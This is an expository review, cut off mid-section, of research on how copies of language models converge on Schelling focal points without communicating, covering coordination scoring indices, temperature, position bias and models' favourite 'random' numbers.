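# Focal-point convergence of language models across model generations

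## Focal points and the problem of matching without communication

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Researchers have since given large language models puzzles like Schelling's. Several runs of a model each choose a number, a word or a meeting place without access to the other runs' answers, and the researchers count how often the choices match.

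Schelling's best-known puzzle concerns two strangers who have to meet in New York City but cannot agree beforehand on a time or place. Any place and time would do, provided they both chose the same ones. When Schelling asked a group of students where and when they would go, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station was no better for meeting than a library or a bar, but it was a traditional meeting place, and each student could expect the others to know that.

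In one of the smaller puzzles, two players each write "heads" or "tails" and win if they write the same word. "Heads" was the choice of 16 of the 22 people in the first role and 15 of the 22 in the second, so randomly formed pairs would match about 58% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. In another, three players have to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Of the people in the three roles, 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 wrote ABC, so all three members of a random trio would write it about 55% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random among the six possible orders, fewer than 3% of trios would have matched. The exercises were informal and had few participants, but luck is a poor explanation for the second result.

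*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) opens with a game in which two players each choose a number between 1 and 100 and receive a prize only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match, so players choosing at random would win 1% of the time. People do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100.

If two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only when their numbers match, standard game theory gives them many solutions. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players choose 73, either would lose the prize by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, as is every other matching pair. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium when both players do it, because every number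 then has a 1% chance of matching the other player's. The game therefore has a hundred equilibria in which the players always match and some in which they rarely do, and the theory provides no reason to prefer 50 to 73.

The number game is a pure coordination game, which rewards players only for making the same choice, so their interests don't conflict. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people each claimed part of $100 and received their claims only if the total did not exceed $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. An even split stands out, but because each player would have liked more than half, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from prominence and how much from fairness or caution. Most tests on language models use pure coordination games because they avoid this difficulty.

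Players are left with salience, the degree to which an option stands out to a given chooser. Aharon and colleagues write it as a function that gives every equilibrium a score of zero or more, and the focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. If both players have the same function and break ties in the same way, they will choose the same option. If their functions differ so that the first player's clear favourite is one the second clearly rejects, there may be no common focal point.

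Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000) proposed four principles to explain what raises the score, and Aharon and colleagues adopt them: uniqueness (the one red square among three blue ones), uniqueness complement (roughly, the one option without a feature that the rest share), centrality and extremeness. In the number game, extremeness favours 1 and 100, while centrality favours 50. The principles therefore narrow a hundred candidates to a handful, and players need some further agreement to settle on one.

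Schelling thought it rational for players to let salience guide their choices, and he was describing how people ought to play as well as how they do. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, reads this as a practical standard. He argues that a theory of correct play should do at least as well as people do without it, and that a theory that ignores the labels "heads" and "tails" does worse.

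### Human experiments and two explanations of them

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) ran Schelling's informal exercises in the laboratory, with controlled conditions and money at stake, and still found the focal-point effect. According to Sugden, substantial majorities still choose "heads" in controlled experiments. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden describe the frequency of coordination in such work as surprisingly high, given that the payoffs are symmetric and only the labels distinguish the options.

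People can match without trying to. Two people who like red will both write "red" when asked for a colour. To separate such coincidences from deliberate matching, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used three instructions. Under "pick", participants chose an answer. Under "guess", they predicted the choice of a randomly assigned partner. Under "coordinate", they tried to match a partner who was also trying to match them. The experiments ran in Amsterdam and Nottingham with around 50 participants, and each city had its own 14 multiple-choice questions. Aharon and colleagues later gave the same questions to language models.

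The instructions also help to decide between two explanations of why people succeed. Both go beyond an older one from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which Sugden discusses. Lewis suggested that people might pick the salient option as a last resort. They might also pick it because they expect others to do that, or because they expect others to expect it, and so on. Lewis thought a mixture of these was most likely.

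Cognitive hierarchy theory models this ladder. A level-0 player picks without considering the partner. Players at higher levels predict what the partner will most probably pick and choose the same thing. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0, a level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 partners, and the higher levels continue in the same way.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning, in which players ask which rule would serve them both if both followed it, and then follow that rule. They do this without predicting what an unthinking partner would choose.

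Level-k theory and team reasoning can predict different choices from the same menu. Suppose the options are cake, ice cream, fruit tart and a bowl of plain rice, and that when told to "pick", 35% of people choose the cake, 30% the ice cream, 30% the tart and 5% the rice. Two pickers then match about 30% of the time. When told to "coordinate", a level-1 player with a good idea of these tastes chooses cake, a level-2 player has even more reason to, and hardly anyone above level 0 should choose rice. Team reasoners choose rice, because people may disagree about which dessert is most popular but can all identify the one option that isn't a dessert. Either theory can explain a high rate of matching, so telling them apart requires checking which option people choose more often when the instruction changes from "pick" to "coordinate".

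One of Bardsley and colleagues' experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Drawing also on questionnaires, they concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context of the decision. In a reanalysis, Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, label each answer by Kraus's four principles. Participants in Amsterdam relied more on extreme options under "pick" and "guess", then shifted under "coordinate" towards options with uniqueness complement, and did better. Participants in Nottingham used most of the principles but not uniqueness complement. The labels are one model's judgement, so the categories are tentative.

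Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, later examined when people use each kind of reasoning. Their games had three equilibria, two of which were interchangeable. The third was always the best choice for a team, even in games where it paid less. For example, suppose that players are paid only if they choose the same option, and that two indistinguishable options pay each player $10 while a distinctive one pays $9. Players who aim for $10 have to guess which of the two options the other will choose, so they get $5 on average, while players who both choose the distinctive option get $9 for certain. Team-like reasoning was more common when the distinctive equilibrium also gave the players more equal payoffs than the others, and less common when both players would have earned more at another equilibrium. People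 can evidently reason in both ways, but the prospect of a higher payoff leads some of them away from the team reasoning that would have served them better.

### When the players are copies of one model

In this literature, a copy is a separate run of the same model. Two copies have the same training and the same weights (the numerical values that training produced), but each has its own context (the text it works from). They share no memory, and neither receives what the other writes.

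Copies of a language model can fail to match even though theirs looks like the easiest coordination problem there could be. They more or less share a built-in salience function, while people have to hope that a stranger finds the same things prominent. But copies lack the second condition, a common way of breaking ties. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws from those probabilities at random, separately for each copy. If 42 and 50 are about equally likely, one copy may well produce 42 and the other 50.

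Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draw matters. If the model gives option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and raising it flattens them. The probability that two copies agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, $\sum_i p_i^2$, which the Coordination Index estimates from a set of runs. If a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, its copies agree 46% of the time. They agree 65% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 37% of the time at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 100%, and so does the agreement rate. The model's preferences stay the same throughout and the calculation doesn't refer to a partner, so an agreement rate is difficult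 to interpret without knowing the temperature.

The contexts may differ too. Experimenters often shuffle the options, so that one copy gets "Paris" first and the other gets it third. Two copies that always pick the first option will agree every time if their lists are identical, but only one time in four if each list has the same four options shuffled independently, which is the rate expected from random choice. Copies can match reliably under shuffling only if their choices depend on the options themselves rather than on their order.

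Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, could plausibly raise or lower agreement. A model that writes out the problem may notice that its partner's list could be in another order, and settle on a rule that does not depend on order. It may also reason that an identical partner will reach whatever conclusion it reaches, an argument usually called superrationality. But the software also samples every word of the reasoning, and a different word early on can lead to a different line of argument. Two copies that would have given the same immediate answer can therefore end up with different answers after reasoning.

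Copies also lack a shared past, which helps people coordinate. Lewis's example was Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they would get a busy signal, and if both waited, the call would not resume. The convention was that the original caller rang back, and it lasted because everyone had seen it work. Copies in a one-off test have no earlier rounds to go by. The nearest substitute is their training text, which records many human conventions and very probably includes Schelling's questions along with the usual answers. A model that replies "Grand Central Terminal, at noon" may therefore be repeating an answer from its training text.

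None of this necessarily applies to two different models. Researchers distinguish self-play, between copies of one model, from cross-play, between different models. In cross-play, the models may not even share a salience function. Aharon and colleagues warn that models with different notions of salience may fail to coordinate even if each is competent on its own.

The distinction also makes it harder to say whether newer models agree more. A new release might concentrate its probability on fewer answers or reason better about what a partner will do, and either change would raise agreement between its copies, while longer reasoning might lower it. If every copy of one generation answered 42 and every copy of the next answered 37, both generations would score perfectly in self-play but never match each other. Theory alone therefore cannot show whether agreement has risen steadily from OpenAI's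 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the Claude, Llama, Qwen and Gemini families, or whether it varies with the family and the task.

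## How the tests are set up and scored

Whether newer models agree more than older ones depends partly on which models play each other, what the prompt tells them, and how experimenters score the answers. Existing tests differ in these respects, so their scores can rarely be compared directly.

### From the prompt to a recorded answer

Aharon and colleagues gave models the 28 multiple-choice questions that people had answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one Nottingham question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The prompt contains the five options with 10 points beside each, the rule for earning the points, and an instruction to put the choice between answer tags so that a program can find it.

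Scoring depends on the instruction. Under "pick", the model earns the points shown on whatever it chooses. Under "guess", it earns the points shown if its prediction is correct. Under "coordinate", both partners earn points if their choices match, and neither does otherwise.

The "coordinate" prompt describes the partner as "another LLM" (large language model) without specifying whether it is the same model, so a model has little basis for assuming that its partner will reason exactly as it does. The prompt also doesn't disclose that the partner's list may be in a different order. Aharon and colleagues found that models often justified choosing the first option on the grounds that another LLM would probably do the same. They call this heuristic largely uninformative, which is true when the lists are in different orders, but the models aren't told that they are.

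Besides this plain version, the researchers tried three prompts with added advice. In "saliency", they advised the model to choose an option entirely different from the rest. In "all-features", they defined the four principles of Kraus and colleagues and ranked them, with uniqueness first and uniqueness complement last. In "culture", they asked the model to choose as a person from Nottingham or Amsterdam would, and under "guess" and "coordinate" they also replaced the LLM partner with a human from that city. Only the plain version tests whether models find a focal point without added advice.

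The study covers more than 20 models. Most come from Meta's Llama 3 line and Alibaba's Qwen 2 and 2.5 lines, and range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The rest are OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The main analysis uses seven of the larger open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because their full chain of thought is visible. The researchers ran the open-weight models at their default temperatures. Defaults can differ between models, and a lower temperature alone raises agreement, so some of the difference in agreement between two models may come from their temperatures.

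A program called a parser then extracts the answers, and it can make mistakes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examined a game called Say the Same Thing, in which two players start with different words and simultaneously choose new ones until they match, for up to 20 rounds. The audit found that 35.7% of the recorded moves were artifacts of the parser, which had mishandled cut-off responses from reasoning models. Such errors could raise a score if the parser turns every broken response into the same string, or lower it if the parser picks up stray words instead of matching answers. Models that write long reasoning are the most exposed to these errors, and many newer models do, so a parsing error could be mistaken for a difference between generations.

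That game also had a scoring fault. Players who matched in round $t$ each received $100 + 5(20 - t)$ points, and players who never matched each received the same smaller amount. Because both players in a game always got the same score, a rating system that compares players with each other recorded every game as a draw and could not rank the models.

Tests with free-text answers also need a rule for what counts as the same answer. *Can LLMs coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with 75 prompts such as "A number between 1 and 10" and "A surprising word". A program put the answers in lower case and removed punctuation, and each of five reasoning models from different companies then earned a point for every other model whose answer matched its own exactly. Under that rule "Paris." matches "paris", but "Everest" does not match "Mount Everest". Multiple-choice questions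 avoid this problem, but they give the models a short list of candidates.

### The Coordination Index

Aharon and colleagues score the answers with the Coordination Index (CI), which they take from the human study *Explaining Focal Points*. Suppose $n$ runs answer a question with $m$ options, and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$. Then

$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

To see where this comes from, draw one run at random. The chance that it chose option $j$ is $m_j/n$. Now draw a second run from those that remain. Of the $n-1$ left, $m_j - 1$ chose option $j$, so the chance that both did is the product of the two fractions. Adding up over the options gives the probability that two randomly chosen runs agree. (The formula in the paper's main text runs the sum to $n$, the number of players, which is a misprint. The appendix sums over the options.)

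Suppose ten copies choose among five options, and the counts are 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The first option contributes $7 \times 6 = 42$, the second $2 \times 1 = 2$, and the third nothing, because only one copy chose it. The denominator is $10 \times 9 = 90$, so the CI is 44/90, or 0.49, which means that two copies drawn at random would agree about half the time.

Squaring the shares and adding them ($0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$) would be simpler, but it overstates agreement because it counts each copy as matching itself. The error is larger in smaller samples. If ten copies chose at random among five options, the sum of the squared shares would average 0.28, while the CI would average the correct 0.20.

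Ten copies is still a small sample. If one of the seven had chosen the second option instead, the CI would have been 0.40, and if one of the two had joined the majority, it would have been 0.62. The ten copies form 45 pairs, but each copy belongs to nine of them, so the score is much less precise than one from 45 independent games.

The points in *Can LLMs coordinate?* are equivalent to the CI. If three of the five models answer 7 and two answer 5, the first three earn two points each and the other two earn one each, for a total of eight. The maximum total is 20, so the CI is 8/20. Each company supplies one model, so every pair is a cross-play pair, and the result doesn't measure how well copies of the same model would agree.

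### Normalising for the number of options

An agreement rate of 50% is what chance produces with two options, but it is far above chance with ten. The Normalised Coordination Index (NCI) accounts for this by multiplying the CI by the number of options. If ten copies choose among five options with counts of 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0, their NCI is $5 \times 44/90 = 2.44$, so they agree about two and a half times as often as random choosers would. Random choice scores about 1. The score falls below 1 when answers are spread more evenly than chance would usually produce, as when two copies choose each of five options, which gives 0.56.

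The highest possible CI is 1, so the highest possible NCI is the number of options. Copies that always agree on heads or tails score 2, less than the ten copies above, which disagree half the time. For the same reason, an average across questions gives more weight to those with more options. Suppose two models each answer a question with two options and another with ten, and each model always agrees with its copies on one question and chooses at random on the other. The model that agrees on the two-option question scores 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. The model that agrees on the ten-option question scores 1 and 10, an average of 5.5.

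One remedy is to rescale every question so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$\frac{CI - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

The ten copies then score 0.36, and the two models that each mastered one question both score 0.5. Aharon and colleagues average the NCI itself over the questions in each city. This does little harm when two models answer the same questions, although longer questions still count for more. Comparing an average with one from a different set of questions, or with a score from another study, is riskier.

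### Why the order of the options matters

Experimenters shuffle the options so that a model can't score well through position bias, its tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. A model that always chooses the first option will score no better than chance if each copy sees a freshly shuffled list, but it can still beat chance if the copies share a few orders.

Aharon and colleagues used three random orders for each question and ran each order 30 times, for a total of 90 runs. Three orders are much better than one, but they can still leave a good deal of position bias in the results. Suppose a model always picks the first of five options. Any two runs with the same order agree, and those make up about a third of all pairs. Runs with different orders agree only if the same option comes first in both. If three different options come first, the counts are 30, 30, 30, 0 and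 0, and the NCI over all 90 runs is 1.63. If exactly two of the orders start with the same option, the NCI is 2.75. The average over the possible orders is about 2.3, even though the model's choices don't depend on what the options are.

People in Nottingham averaged 2.18 under "coordinate", so a model that chose only by position could get a score that looks human. On a Nottingham question about Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, the models did choose the first option almost every time. Comparing only runs that listed the options in different orders would bring a purely positional model's score back to chance on average, and would need no new data.

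### Copies of one model or a pool of several

Aharon and colleagues report many of their scores for groups of models. They merge the answers of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (all with 70 billion parameters) and compute one NCI for the group. They do the same for Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, and their main comparison with people combines all seven of the larger open-weight models.

Pooling makes sense for that comparison because the human score comes from a group of different people, and a group of different models is a closer counterpart than 90 runs of a single model. Pooling is much less suitable for finding out whether copies of one model agree. Suppose one model chooses Saturday night in all 90 of its runs, and another chooses Friday lunchtime in all 90 of its runs. The pool has 90 votes for each option and a CI of about 0.50. If both models instead split evenly, with 45 runs for each option, the pooled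 counts and the score are the same. But copies of one model always agree in the first case and agree about half the time in the second.

If $k$ models contribute the same large number of runs, the pooled agreement rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{k}\,a_{\text{self}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,a_{\text{cross}}$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the average rate between copies of one model and $a_{\text{cross}}$ the average rate between different models. In a pool of seven, only about one pair in seven consists of copies. The share is a third for the three Llama models and a half for the two Qwen models. Sampling error aside, the pooled rate can never exceed the average self-play rate, and it equals that rate only if all the models distribute their answers identically. A low pooled score is therefore weak evidence that copies fail to match.

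The changing shares also complicate one of the paper's findings. Aharon and colleagues report that models from one family coordinate substantially better than the mixed group because their outputs are less diverse. Some of that improvement would appear even if related models agreed no more often than unrelated ones. Suppose copies of the same model agree 80% of the time and any two different models agree 40% of the time. The pool of seven would then score 46%, a pool of three 53% and a pool of two 60%. Showing that related models share focal points would require comparing cross-play within a family with cross-play between families, leaving out the pairs of copies.

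Pooling also hides changes between generations. Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 are successive releases, and the same combined answers would give the same merged score whether agreement between copies had risen or fallen from the first release to the last.

### Measuring the gain from trying to match

Even a clean self-play score does not show whether the copies were trying to match or would have given the same answer anyway. The Schelling Point test in OpenAI's evals repository, a public collection of tests for language models, addresses this. Several copies of a model receive the same words in different orders. In one condition, the prompt asks each copy to choose a word and does not mention matching. In the other, it tells the copies to choose the same word. The main score, the coordination gain, is the agreement rate in the second condition minus the rate in the first.

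Suppose the words are "river", "candle", "apple" and "winter". A copy asked only to choose a word may take the first one listed, or one the model favours. If the copies given the second prompt take the first word in alphabetical order, they will all choose "apple" however the lists are arranged. The gain measures the agreement added by that change of rule, and excludes any that was already there, such as agreement from a strong preference for "river" in both conditions.

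The gain and the raw rate can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose copies of one model agree 20% of the time when the prompt does not mention matching and 50% when it does, while copies of another go from 60% to 70%. The second model has the higher raw rate, but the first has the larger gain, at 30 percentage points against 10. Someone who needs copies to give the same answer would do better with the second model, but the first provides better evidence that a model changes its choice because it has a partner to match.

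Copies that already agree 95% of the time can improve by 5 points at most, so a newer model with more concentrated habits could show a smaller gain than its predecessor even if it were just as good at adapting. The gain is also noisier than either of the two agreement rates it is calculated from. If each rate is uncertain by about 5 points and the errors are independent, the gain is uncertain by about 7 points.

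The same subtraction, "coordinate" minus "pick", works for the human questions once the NCI is converted back into an agreement rate. The conversion is needed because an NCI rise from 2 to 3 is a gain of 20 percentage points on a question with five options but 10 points on a question with ten.

### Matches that earn no credit

Some tests count a match only if it is on the answer that the experimenters consider correct. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 14 models with an identical copy and gave the two copies different professions, so that they couldn't rely on having read the same prompt. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon have to choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", which each sees in a random order.

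The expected answer depends on what each player knows about the other's profession. If both players know both professions, it is "stitches", the word that connects them. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon can't work out what they have in common. If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession. They count a match on any other word separately, as "accidental".

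The stricter score makes lucky matches rarer. Two players choosing at random from four words agree 25% of the time, but they agree on the expected word only about 6% of the time. However, the stricter score also excludes two copies that both choose "scalpel" when the expected word is "stitches", even though they have done exactly what the prompt asked and may have had a consistent reason for it. The strict score therefore measures one kind of reasoning about a partner, while the agreement rate counts matches on the expected word and on any other word.

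In the study by Rocca and colleagues, each model played 90 games spread across ten scenarios, three states of knowledge and three prompts, whereas Aharon and colleagues ran each question 90 times. Each combination of knowledge and prompt has only ten games, so a single game changes the result for that combination by 10 percentage points. Rocca and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the scenarios, then tested it on them along with 13 other models. Its associations helped determine which word counted as the link between two professions, which may have given it an advantage.

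## Agreement that comes from shared habits

Copies of a model often agree simply because they have the same habits. When the prompt and the settings are the same, every copy draws its answer from the same probability distribution. The chance that two copies agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 46% for three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The three probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the agreement rate rises to 65% even though the model itself is unchanged.

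Many studies report only how often a model gave its most common answer, but that is enough to estimate roughly how often two copies agree. If the most common answer has probability $p$, the agreement rate is at least $p^2$, the chance that both copies give that answer. It is at most $p$, because the second copy matches any given answer from the first with probability at most $p$.

The squaring rule for temperature is exact only when the answer is a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that small open-weight models assign to each number, and pointed out that temperature applies to each token separately. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time. In 60% of cases it starts with 4 and then writes 2 or 7 equally often, and otherwise it writes 73. The most common answer is then 73, at 40%,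 with 42 and 47 at 30% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the model starts with 4 in 69% of cases, so 42 and 47 rise to about 35% each and overtake 73, which drops to 31%. Agreement falls from 34% to 33%.

More often, lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer more common, as expected. When Ansari lowered the temperature of Qwen3-0.6B from 1 to 0.7, its most likely number between 1 and 30 rose from 36% to 58% of the replies that consisted only of a number. But the effect on the final answer is harder to predict for a model that reasons before answering, because it may write hundreds of tokens first.

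### Favourite "random" numbers

Requests for a random number are a good way to observe habits, because copies that chose randomly would usually give different answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked six models for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 200 times each at a temperature of 1. Copies choosing uniformly would agree 1% of the time. The last column of the table gives the range of agreement rates that are possible given the share of answers that went to each model's most common number.

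| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Implied agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 83–84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 79–80% |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 77.5% | 60–65% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 11–33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 2–11% |

Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score perfectly in a matching game even without being told to match. Without that instruction, copies of GPT-5.4 agree on this prompt far less often than copies of the much older GPT-4o.

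The expected agreement rate between two different models is the sum, over all answers, of one model's probability times the other's. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both favour 42, so they would match at least 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 would match at most 11% of the time, although each agrees very reliably with its own copies.

Different models share favourite numbers more often when the range is short. Ansari tested 33 combinations of a model and a prompt format. All the models had instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and no more than 8 billion parameters. When the range was 1 to 5, the number 3 was the most likely answer in 30 of the 33 combinations. When it was 1 to 10, the number 7 was the most likely answer in 28. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, but it was the most likely answer in only 13. Instruction tuning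 is one possible cause of these preferences, since it made the answers less evenly spread in all 15 model pairs that Ansari compared.

The tuned models almost never chose either end of the range, and between 1 and 100 they almost never chose multiples of 10. People who are trying to match often choose 1, 50 or 100, which these models avoid. A model's habit can therefore lead its copies to agree often on a number that few human partners would choose.

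Habits also depend on the prompt. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 calls to six models in seven languages and at six temperatures. The models' most common answers mostly stayed the same as the temperature changed, but the language could have a large effect. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time when asked in English for a number from 1 to 10, but only 34% of the time when asked in Japanese.

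A change of wording within one language can have as large an effect. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked models for six numbers from 1 to 49, which can be combined in almost 14 million ways. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only eight different combinations in 200 answers. Under two of the four wordings, it gave a single combination 96% of the time, so two copies of it would agree on all six numbers at least 92% of the time. Grok 4.5 gave its most common combination in 8% of answers when asked for "six different random numbers", and in 72% when asked for lottery numbers. Żatuchin did not check whether the providers were returning stored answers to repeated prompts, which would make the models look more predictable than they are.

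Telling a model to vary its answers does not reliably break the habit. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 runs. Two copies that followed the instruction would have agreed 58% of the time. When the researchers ruled out 42 in the number task, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52% of its answers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, and 10 of the models failed to reproduce any of them.

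GPT-4o also answered "heads" in 85% of its supposedly random coin flips, so two copies would agree about 75% of the time. Two fair coins would match half the time, and nothing in the task rewarded the copies for matching. A high agreement rate alone is therefore weak evidence of strategic skill.

Models from different developers share some habits in longer texts. 404 Media reported that Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University collected 20,000 stories from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. More than 88% of the stories contained words from the same set of 11, which included the names Elias and Elara and the occupation lighthouse keeper, with little difference between models. This percentage is not an agreement rate, because two stories can each contain one of the 11 words without sharing any.

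### Choosing freely from a list

The same pattern appears in the multiple-choice "pick" questions that Aharon and colleagues took from the human experiments. In the Amsterdam set, the Normalised Coordination Index, on which random choice scores about 1, was 2.02 for the merged Llama models, 1.77 for the merged Qwen models and 1.12 for people. In the Nottingham set, the scores were 2.21, 1.99 and 1.20. People's tastes varied so much that two people matched only slightly more often than random choosers would. The models matched about twice as often as random choosers, although the prompt did not mention a partner.

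One Nottingham question offers champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. The larger open-weight models mostly picked chocolate or money and scored 2.8, while people spread their choices more widely and scored 1.46. On another question, about times of the week, the models chose only two of the five options, while people used all of them. An even split between two of five options scores about 2.5, so a model can score well above people without consistently choosing the same option.

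The researchers presented each question's options in only three orders, so position bias alone could produce scores as high as those of the Llama and Qwen models. The scores therefore do not show how much of the agreement comes from a preference for particular options.

### Position bias and the question about states

The clearest case of position bias is the Nottingham question that lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When people had to predict a partner's choice or match it, they converged on Florida, with scores of 2.77 and 2.88. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to Florida's fame as a holiday destination. When people simply picked an option, their choices were more scattered, with a score of 1.20. The models chose the first option almost every time, and advising them to choose like someone from Nottingham did not help.

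Advice to choose the option most unlike the others had a much larger effect. The models moved almost entirely to Ontario, the only option that is not a US state. Under "pick" they scored 4.96 out of 5, so two runs agreed about 99% of the time. The models could evidently tell that Ontario was the odd one out, but they seldom acted on this until a prompt advised it. Under "coordinate", they scored only 2.86 with the same advice, or about 57% agreement. Perhaps the mention of a partner led them back to the first option, since models often justified that choice by what another language model would do.

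The favoured position differs between models. In tests of older systems, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first option, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose middle positions relatively often on questions with five options. If two models with different habits receive identical lists, each may agree with its own copies but not with the other model.

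Position bias matters less when a question has a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy with the correct answer in each of four positions. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 5.1 points, and models built for extended reasoning showed almost no position bias.

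That improvement may not carry over to coordination games, because a choice among equally good options has no right answer to outweigh the effect of list position. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, when set to reason at length, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option anyway.

### What shuffling removes and what it leaves

Shuffling the options separates a preference for a position in the list from a preference for a particular option. Suppose a model takes the first of five options half the time and chooses Florida the other half. If two copies receive the same list, they always agree when Florida is first and agree half the time otherwise, which averages 60% over all possible orders. If each copy receives its own shuffled list, Florida gets 60% of the choices and each other option gets 10%, so the copies agree 40% of the time. This is 20 points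 lower than with a shared list, but still twice the rate expected by chance, because the preference for Florida does not depend on the order.

When options are lettered, a model may favour the letter A rather than the first position, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that shuffling the answers cannot distinguish these two habits. Shuffling still prevents either habit from inflating the score, as long as the scoring program compares the options and not the letters. If two copies both answer "A" but A stands for Florida in one list and Nevada in the other, they have not matched. Aharon and colleagues avoided the problem by using no letters and asking for the option's text.

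Shuffling the options also leaves the wording of the question unchanged, and shared wording can lead copies to the same answer. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as various imaginary people, with 50 runs for each combination of person and question. In 57 of 100 combinations, all 50 answers were identical. The researchers measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1.61 when five answers are equally common. Average entropy rose from 0.15 to 0.56 when they varied both the order of the options and the phrasing of the question, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Much of the agreement therefore depended on the question's exact wording and the order of its options, but the answers remained far from evenly spread even when both varied.

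## Agreement that comes from trying to match

Copies can match by habit without knowing that they have a partner, but deliberate matching takes four steps. A copy has to recognise that it is in a game where an answer earns nothing unless its partner gives the same one, form some view of how the partner will choose, find an option that both would select, and commit to it.

Copies that find the same candidate answers must still choose the same one, a step that is easy to overlook. Suppose two copies have to name the same letter, and each notices that A comes first and that E is the most common letter in English. If each then chooses between A and E at random, they match only half the time, even though neither made an earlier mistake. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models this task, and 50% of the answers were E and 46% were A. These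 percentages combine all the models, so some of the split may be between models rather than between copies of the same model.

### Three ways to find a common answer

A copy can try to predict the answer its partner usually gives. Ballestero and colleagues call this secondary salience, because the copy relies on a belief about what is salient to its partner. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so that two copies match 46% of the time without trying. If every copy identified the most common answer and gave it, they would match every time. If each copy identified it only 80% of the time and otherwise gave the second most common answer, they would match 68% of the time.

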